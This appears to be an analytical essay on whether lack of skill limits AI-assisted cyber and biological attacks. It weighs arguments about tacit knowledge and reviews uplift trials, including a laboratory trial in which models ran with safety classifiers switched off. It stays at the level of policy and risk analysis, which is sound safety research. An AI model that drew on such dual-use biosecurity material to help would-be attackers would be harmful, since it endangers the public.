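If skill were the main constraint on attackers, better models should lead to more attacks. AI is already helping people find and fix software flaws faster than before, according to the head of the NCSC. The NCSC head said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

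Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that people find. If that share stays steady as the number of recorded flaws grows, it gives no sign that attackers have reached a fixed limit on how many flaws they can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 2% of recorded flaws each year while the yearly total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The number of exploited flaws then also doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000. If attackers had the time or the people to exploit only 1,000 a year, the share would have fallen to 1%.

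The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target. A larger number of recorded flaws does not necessarily mean that software has become less safe, because software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it. The repair helps only customers who install it. The share of a year's recorded flaws that have been exploited can also rise later, since attackers need time to use the newest ones.

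*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin describes a similar position in early November, when the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The NCSC head was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not that AI had invented new ways to attack.

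Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the AI agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The attackers' bottleneck had been the labour of attacking many poorly protected organisations. Cheap open models were enough to reduce that labour, and the attackers did not need a model that could find unknown flaws or defeat a well-protected network.

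## Tacit knowledge as a limit on biological weapons

Lack of skill used to keep most people from attacking computer networks, but AI has quickly weakened that limit. Researchers disagree about whether the need to do much of the work by hand in a laboratory makes lack of skill a firmer limit on biological weapons. The skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't fully learn from written instructions. In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy says that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé, and he compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship.

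*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, wrote in 1945 about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but often cannot put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that science also depends on know-how that researchers pick up through tradition and practice. If building a biological weapon requires such knowledge, and few would-be attackers can get it, then this requirement limits the chance of an attack, just as the need for a disloyal employee limited the chance of the invented blackout.

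### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has argued for more than a decade that tacit knowledge is a limit of this kind. Her article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, criticises the claim that each new technology puts biological weapons within reach of untrained people. Commentators have made this claim repeatedly since the 1980s. An earlier critique, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined almost anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage.

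Her main example is the Soviet facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which was supposed to produce a biological weapon designed by scientists at a Russian institute. The staff had extensive written protocols and samples but could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the local equipment, conditions and skills then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Staff at another Soviet facility, working on a different weapon, also failed until the weapon's designers came to help.

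Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such failures by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge:

| Kind | Who holds it | Why it is hard to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | One person, after years of practice | Some of it is unconscious, so others can learn it only by working alongside that person for a long time |
| Team | A group working on a common project | No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the group splits up |
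| Organisational | An institution, in its habits, ways of reasoning and division of work | It depends on how the institution runs, and a badly run one keeps people from learning from each other |

No single person can have all of this knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers all of it necessary to repeat past work or adapt it to a new purpose. A group can build up the knowledge over time, but most secret programmes start with little relevant expertise.

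Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments of AI look only at the first stage, in which someone designs or obtains a dangerous organism. Turning the organism into a weapon takes several more stages, each needing different skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. The stages must also fit together, which she calls the integration challenge. A group that buys equipment and materials wherever it can may find that they don't match, and then has to do more research to make them work together.

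This is a sound reason for judging the whole programme, because a sequence is no more likely to succeed than its least likely stage. But help with the first stage can still matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of completing the first stage and, if it does, a 1% chance of completing the rest. Its overall chance is 0.1%. If an AI model made the first stage certain and did nothing for the others, the overall chance could rise tenfold to 1%, the limit set by the later stages. The increase would be smaller if the groups that needed the model's help were also worse at the later stages, which seems likely.

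### Brent and McKelvey's reply

RAND published the opposing case on 31 December 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge for a technical project that people cannot easily put into words, so anything that someone manages to explain is no longer tacit. They divide the skill a project requires into separate capabilities and argue that an AI model can give verbal guidance on each.

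As evidence, they describe a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who learned from material on the internet and made explosives for a 2011 attack. They also review past efforts to document how laboratories carry out certain procedures, and report conversations with three AI models released in 2024, whose guidance on a laboratory task they judged accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

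The Norwegian case is a good counterexample to the idea that complicated technical work always requires a teacher. Brent and McKelvey consider the man's work more complex than the relevant biological work. But *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* points out that his notes show following instructions was not enough, because he kept meeting unexpected problems and had to solve them himself. He seems to have gained tacit knowledge by practising alone. If so, his success does not show that a person could do such work without practice.

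The step from explosives to biology is also uncertain. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who interviewed biologists about laboratory skill, explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, while in biology it can multiply until it ruins the work. The Norwegian is known because he succeeded, so his case can refute the claim that untrained people never manage such things, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

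The conversations with AI models tested whether the guidance was accurate, not whether a beginner could follow it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that someone without basic training would not notice the errors in a model's advice, and that even perfect instructions would not give them laboratory skills. Only trials in which beginners do the physical work can settle how much these limits matter.

### What can be put into words

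The two sides disagree partly because they use the term "tacit knowledge" differently. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that some analysts reduce it to laboratory tips that better tools can easily turn into text. She accepts that scientists working side by side can put some know-how into words, but thinks the rest cannot be passed on that way. Brent and McKelvey expect that most of what matters can be passed on in words.

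AI developers have tested models on the tacit knowledge that can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, which OpenAI gives as the 80th-percentile score for experts with doctorates. None beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These results are from August 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

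A multiple-choice test can cover only knowledge that somebody has put into words. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has much of the unpublished advice an experienced colleague might give, but it is not evidence of skills that nobody can describe. This is consistent with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that AI systems can supply "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further and lists AI as a substitute for "previously tacit knowledge" that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

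*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory for handling an instrument, and an AI assistant may do little to provide it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of adjustments that people could describe but seldom write down, so a good assistant could supply many of them. "Communal" tacit knowledge arises when people combine several fields of expertise. According to the paper, AI should help with this too, because a model can draw on many disciplines at once.

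Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute the last point. She holds that a team's knowledge includes more than what each member knows, and that it depends on their having worked together. A model trained on the literature of every relevant field could replace a missing specialist, but it would lack the team's shared experience of a particular laboratory. It is unclear how much a small group needs that experience, especially if the group is starting from scratch rather than trying to reproduce an old team's work.

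### Necessary or only helpful?

The chance that a group acquires tacit knowledge is an upper limit on its chance of a successful attack only if success requires that knowledge. If the knowledge only makes success more likely, an analyst also has to add the chance of succeeding without it. For example, if a group has a 1% chance of acquiring the knowledge and a 2% chance of succeeding without it through luck, persistence or good advice, the upper limit is 3%.

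The Soviet example is strong evidence that documents alone were not enough, because the staff at Stepnogorsk had been given far more than an outsider could expect to find and still failed. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge could not be put into words. The visiting scientists could watch their colleagues work, answer questions and suggest corrections, and some of what they passed on may have been advice that nobody had thought to write down. An AI model can also answer questions, so the failure of the written protocol does not show that a model would fail too.

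Even with the visiting designers' help, including whatever tacit knowledge they could share, the staff then needed three years of experiments to adapt the procedure. More advice might have shortened this work but could not have replaced it. This suggests that part of the limit was the time needed for on-site experiments, rather than a lack of knowledge that someone else already had.

The facility also succeeded in the end, so the need for tacit knowledge delayed the Soviet programme but did not stop it. A delay is a limit only over a fixed period. If a group needs at least five years, it has no chance of succeeding within three, but it might still succeed within twenty. A group that attracts police attention, runs out of money or loses members may never get those five years. The effect of the delay therefore depends partly on these other risks, which an analyst also has to estimate.

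Scientists disagree about how much physical skill the work takes. Olvera concludes that tacit knowledge is a real barrier today for anyone without a mentor and years of failed attempts, though not a permanent one. A reader who had worked with similar materials replied that Olvera's essay exaggerated slightly, since basic coordination and first-year university chemistry were enough for most of the handling it described. Both may be right if most of the work is easy but a few operations are hard, because the hardest operation then sets the limit.

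Even if everyone agreed that tacit knowledge was necessary, a group's chance of acquiring it would be difficult to estimate. Analysts can count laboratories and equipment shipments, but not people's hands-on skills. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, warns that AI tools for monitoring weapons programmes miss these skills too, because they work only with data that people can quantify or write down.

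### From state programmes to small groups

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best-documented example is a large programme run by a superpower, whereas much of the concern about AI involves individuals and small groups. To conclude from the superpower's struggles that a small group would have no chance, one must assume that the group is trying to do the same thing and that the superpower did not cause its own problems.

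Some of the Soviet programme's problems clearly came from secrecy. In her book on the subject, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts the Soviet programme after 1972 with the American one before 1969, according to a review published by the Arms Control Association. The American programme allowed scientists to share what they knew, while the Soviet one compartmentalised knowledge, which left little room for creativity. Secrecy therefore accounts for part of the five years at Stepnogorsk. Three people working in one room would not have that problem, but they would have far fewer skills to share.

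A state may also want more from a weapon than a terrorist does, because armies need weapons they can produce in quantity, store and rely on. Endy notes in the interview that the impact of an attack would depend on the scope of the attacker's objectives. A small group with modest aims might be able to skip some of the stages that held up the Soviet programme, but it would probably do much less damage as a result. A limit on the likelihood of a large attack may therefore hold even if a limit on the likelihood of any attack does not.

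*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found the same constraints in two smaller programmes, South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Secrecy made the constraints worse, because people who are hiding cannot freely consult others. Aum had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, according to Olvera, yet its biological attack in Tokyo harmed nobody. The reader who criticised Olvera's essay attributed this to "freakish incompetence" that might not be repeated, and pointed to another group's relatively successful attack in 1984.

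Two programmes are too few to support a tight bound. Even if both count as complete failures and are typical of such groups, the usual 95% confidence limit would allow a success rate of up to about 78%. The programmes also had no access to AI. They are more useful as evidence about the causes of failure. Aum had both money and qualified members, and its failure shows that neither is sufficient.

Governments can also strengthen the constraint. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum as cases in which the mere threat of an inspection or police activity led a programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy records. Such interruptions are particularly damaging to biological programmes because the material is sensitive to changes in its surroundings. She therefore recommends export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans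 these weapons, before new restrictions on technology.

### Novices and trained scientists

A limit on what beginners can do may not apply to people who already work in laboratories. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the debate over synthetic biology, found that discussions of misuse repeatedly shifted to amateurs and other outsiders, and tended to treat universities, companies and government laboratories as legitimate by definition. Yet the FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

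The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet biological attacks have remained extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains in the article that people with the skills to use a biological weapon don't necessarily want to. If that is the whole explanation, lack of intent limits attacks by trained people, and the need for tacit knowledge hardly does.

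According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, even a comprehensive understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily become expertise in weapons. The Soviet example supports this, since the people who struggled at Stepnogorsk were professionals. On this view, trained scientists still face a barrier, though a lower one than beginners do.

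Attacks would be rare whether trained people lack only the wish to do harm or still lack some necessary expertise, so their rarity cannot show which explanation is right. In the first case, a better model would not change much. In the second, a model that supplied the missing expertise would make trained people more dangerous, and might increase the danger from them more than from beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own argument supports that possibility, because she thinks experts are better able to interpret a model's advice and may find it useful for diagnosing problems, although they would still have to check it in the laboratory.

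In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey complained that existing tests overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled. An analyst therefore needs a separate limit for each level of skill. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), for example, estimates that without further help from AI, about 20% of biologists with laboratory doctorates could do the required laboratory work, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates and 0.1% of other people.

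### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to assess whether a few trained organisations or many amateurs pose the greater danger. Their "risk chain" runs from an actor's intent to a biological event, and the actor has to complete every step.

Sandberg and Nelson gave each actor a level of power, and assumed that weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. If f(x) is the number of actors with power x, and p(x) is their chance of passing each of N equally hard and independent steps, then the expected number of successes among them is

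f(x) × p(x)^N.

The first factor favours weak actors and the second favours strong ones. The balance between them depends on N. In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of passing a step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Number of steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
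| 8 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.6 |

Sandberg and Nelson also found that if an attack happened, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source. A technology that removes a step may therefore matter more than one that makes a step slightly easier.

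Differences in intent can reverse the result. In the example, every actor tries. If only one weak actor in 1,000 and one strong actor in ten try, ten weak actors and one strong one remain. With four steps, the expected number of successes is then 0.08 for the weak actors and 0.66 for the strong one, so the strong actor is the greater danger even when the chain is short.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. A need for tacit knowledge could make one step the hardest. In the four-step case with everyone trying, if one step requires tacit knowledge that only one weak actor in 1,000 has, the expected number of successes among weak actors falls from 81 to 0.27. If an AI model then raised their chance at that step back to 30%, the number would return to 81, a 300-fold increase, while the strong actors would gain almost nothing.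 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees with Brent and McKelvey about whether tacit knowledge is that scarce and whether an AI model can supply it.

The model avoids one of the errors that affected the cyberattack estimates, because it calculates the chance of success separately for each level of power instead of averaging experts with beginners. It still assumes that the steps are independent for any given actor. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, adds that such a chain may oversimplify parts of a scenario and that real attackers may not go through every step. The main result is also conditional on an attack, so governments can use it to decide whom to suspect or watch, but not to limit their estimate of how likely an attack is.

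Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for newly designed weapons capable of a global catastrophe, one late step in development is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, and that only a well-funded organisation that set out to do harm could complete it. Montague thinks AI would not make this step much easier, because it requires real-world evidence that computing cannot replace. If that is right, an AI model could teach laboratory skills to every beginner without making such a catastrophe much more likely. However, the argument is theoretical, and Montague did not measure how hard the step is. The argument also doesn't apply to weapons based on diseases that scientists already know well, which Montague considers less dangerous but not harmless.

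## Comparison with studies that measure uplift

Much of the evidence in the dispute over tacit knowledge comes from old weapons programmes whose members had no AI. Uplift studies instead measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the word *uplift* mainly for abilities that could create risk, though it also covers beneficial ones.

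### How an uplift trial works

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so researchers choose a harmless task that needs some of the same skills. They recruit people like those they are worried about, often beginners, and randomly assign them to use either the internet and an AI model or, in the control group, only the internet. The researchers then compare how many people in each group complete the task.

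Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined than people who don't. If chance decides who gets the model, any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. A difference in results too large to be luck is then probably due to the model.

Uplift studies need a control group because much biological information is already online. Suppose 30% of people with a model complete a task. If 20% complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. If 30% do, there is no uplift, even if the model's advice looked impressive.

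### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

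The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to the model group and 76 to the internet-only group. The model group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group.

Participants worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the organisers kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant. They had no written procedure or teacher, but could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

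Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success. The tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three. The paper gives most of the other results as differences and ratios, from which the percentages below are calculated.

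| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure is 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

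Of the four tasks, growing cells came closest to showing a benefit from using models. The group with models reached the goal about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested the four tasks separately and didn't adjust for running multiple tests. If models had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

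The researchers also counted how many people reached each of 22 intermediate steps, and the count was higher in the model group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets far in a task is counted at every step along the way. It still suggests that models helped beginners get started, even if few of them finished.

### What the interval leaves open

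A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved a result. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the three core tasks, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from assumptions about plausible values and revises them in light of the data. They estimated that a model makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% *credible interval* is 0.74 to 2.62, so if the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

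This does not show a benefit, because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect, and some values at which models hinder people. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, since ratios of 1.5 and 2 are well inside the interval. In this analysis, the probability that models help is 85.5%, and a large effect, with a ratio above 2.62, is unlikely. The researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

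The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But the control group's rate was 6.6%, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%. Greenland's criticism of specialists who treat a lack of significance as evidence of no effect applies to anyone who cites this trial as proof that AI doesn't help.

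### Larger effects on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with models beat them on three.

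The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants, who did most of the written questions, alternated between using models and not using them instead of staying in one randomly chosen group. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It is also hard to interpret 4.16 as a plain ratio of average scores, because the paper describes a roughly fourfold gain as the most extreme on any set of questions. Still, the effect is far too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

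Better models don't explain the difference between the two studies either, since both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A more likely explanation is what the participant has to contribute. In the computer study, a participant could score well by passing on the model's answer, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. In a laboratory, the participant has to do the physical work the answer describes and notice when something has gone wrong.

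The type of computer task also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some never used it, and others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

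Gupta and colleagues found no "material" uplift in biology, which had 139 of the participants. They counted uplift as material only if scores improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon changed the model until they no longer did. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the grades are opinions about whether a plan would work.

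A small trial reveals much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning exercise in which 20 novices used either a new model called Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but comparing the two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search.

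### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a virus that is difficult to produce, but whose production scientists had already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

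The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their procedures were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Results from groups this small vary a good deal. An earlier group using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, although its members could spread the work over an extra day.

Every procedure had at least two critical failures. This looks like a constraint, since success requires avoiding all 18 critical failures. But with no successes out of 12, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 22%. A written mistake may also be less decisive in practice than in the grading if a skilled person notices it at the bench. On the other hand, Anthropic stresses that even a perfect procedure would be very hard to carry out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

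Two months later, Anthropic asked five three-person teams to plan imaginary biological catastrophes with the help of Claude Mythos 5. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate, defensive exercise, teams worked on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Every team had an expert in using AI. Three teams also had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a more general biologist. Two of the teams with a general biologist did better than every team with a specialist. Graders estimated that without AI the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days instead of 16 hours.

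Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to be sure, because even if all six had been equally good, general teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Neither exercise included a group without AI, so they compare levels of expertise and do not measure uplift directly.

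Anthropic uses such results to judge whether a model could replace the rare expertise needed for new kinds of weapon. In an independent review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that most of Anthropic's case depends on models failing to show good judgement and original ideas in exercises with human participants. This argument is an inability case of the kind that Google DeepMind describes, and it needs new evidence for each new model.

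### Testing a constraint in the laboratory

An uplift trial can test a constraint if someone first states it as a claim about what people cannot do. For example, biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, who shows them how to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If beginners could not learn this on their own, few people in the internet-only group would have succeeded, but more than half did. An analyst who had treated this step as the tightest limit on beginners would have to drop that bound.

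Five people in the laboratory trial completed the three core tasks with only the internet, which also refutes the claim that nobody can do so without a teacher. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that few beginners can complete the tasks in eight weeks. Four of the 77 people using models succeeded, so the upper end of a standard 95% interval for their success rate is about 13%. An analyst could use 13% as an upper bound on the probability of completing the tasks, but only for one person who resembles the participants and uses mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

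The 13% might not hold for an actual attacker, and it is hard to know whether real conditions would be easier or harder. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process or hide what they were doing. But they could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and a determined person might continue for longer than eight weeks.

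The results also test whether multiplying the success rates of individual stages gives a good estimate for the whole sequence. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding with cells, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all three core tasks. In the internet-only group, multiplying the rates for those two tasks gives 18.4% × 11.8% = 2.2%, but 6.6% of participants completed all three, three times as many. In the model group, the product is 2.8% and the actual rate was 5.2%. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the other.

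Why people fail matters as much as how often they fail. The Los Alamos pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that a lack of skill holds untrained people back more often than a lack of knowledge. Some of the larger trial's results fit that view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because techniques are easier to show than to describe.

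A different problem in the DNA task was that models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but got them right at about the same rate. These participants therefore failed partly because of wrong information, which a more accurate model could correct. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that hands-on skill sets a lasting limit has to separate failures caused by a lack of that skill from failures caused by the models' errors.

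The trial also tested expert judgement, on which many constraint arguments depend. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecasters | Predicted completion, internet only | Predicted completion, with models |
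|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking is uncertain, but their forecasts suggest that a specialist's sense of how hard a step is should not be treated as a bound. They underestimated the constraint, whereas the common assumption about growing cells had overestimated how hard beginners would find it.

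Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without. They seem to have thought that a fivefold improvement at this step would raise the overall risk much less than fivefold. That is reasonable, because a beginner who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles, and some outbreaks would not involve beginners at all.

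### The missing laboratory trials with experts

Researchers have tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory and whether they help trained biologists with written tasks, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether they help trained biologists with physical laboratory work.

| Participants | On a computer or on paper | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gains on questions; no material uplift in Amazon's biology plans | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
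| Trained biologists | Better procedures with models, all with critical failures | No published trial |

Such a trial would be difficult to run. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is original than when it follows an established procedure. Research on dangerous subjects also needs closer oversight. The researcher argues that people should start testing designs for these trials now.

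The results for novices are a poor guide to what a trial with experts would find. Experts might gain more, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument suggests. Anthropic saw signs of this with Mythos 5.1, as users who did not know how to challenge the model missed its errors more often. But experts might also gain little, because they can already do most of what a model would help with.

Even a small gain for experts could matter more than a large one for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about governments and groups with similar resources, which may get less relative help from AI but have the staff and equipment to use it. On Righetti's figures, if a model increased the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could do the laboratory work by half, that share would rise from 20% to 30%. If it quadrupled the share among people without a scientific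 background, that share would rise only from 0.1% to 0.4%, though there are vastly more people in this group.

Without a trial of trained people, an analyst has no measured rate to use in a bound for them. Using the 13% limit for beginners would be a mistake, because biologists may well exceed it without any AI.

### The case for each method

Trials can show that a plausible argument is wrong. Most of the people who forecast the laboratory trial expected models to help substantially, which was reasonable given that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial found no such benefit. It also measured how many novices succeed without AI, which had been a matter of opinion. If a later trial finds a much higher success rate with models, researchers can compare it with these results to see how much has changed.

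The main weakness of trials is how long they take. According to METR, four people worked on this one for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for the best models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and testing several models together, since most of the $1.9 million cost was fixed and adding another model is cheap.

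Each trial also covers only a small part of a threat. The laboratory trial did not test whether volunteers could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and no ethics board would approve a test of whether they could escape the police or release a disease. A constraint argument can include these obstacles, using evidence from past crimes and weapons programmes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every route to some biological attack needs a material that at most 2% of would-be attackers could obtain. A would-be attacker's chance of success is then at most 2%, however good the model is. If a new model raised success in the laboratory from 5% to 50%, an uplift trial would measure a tenfold improvement, but the 2% bound would stay the same.

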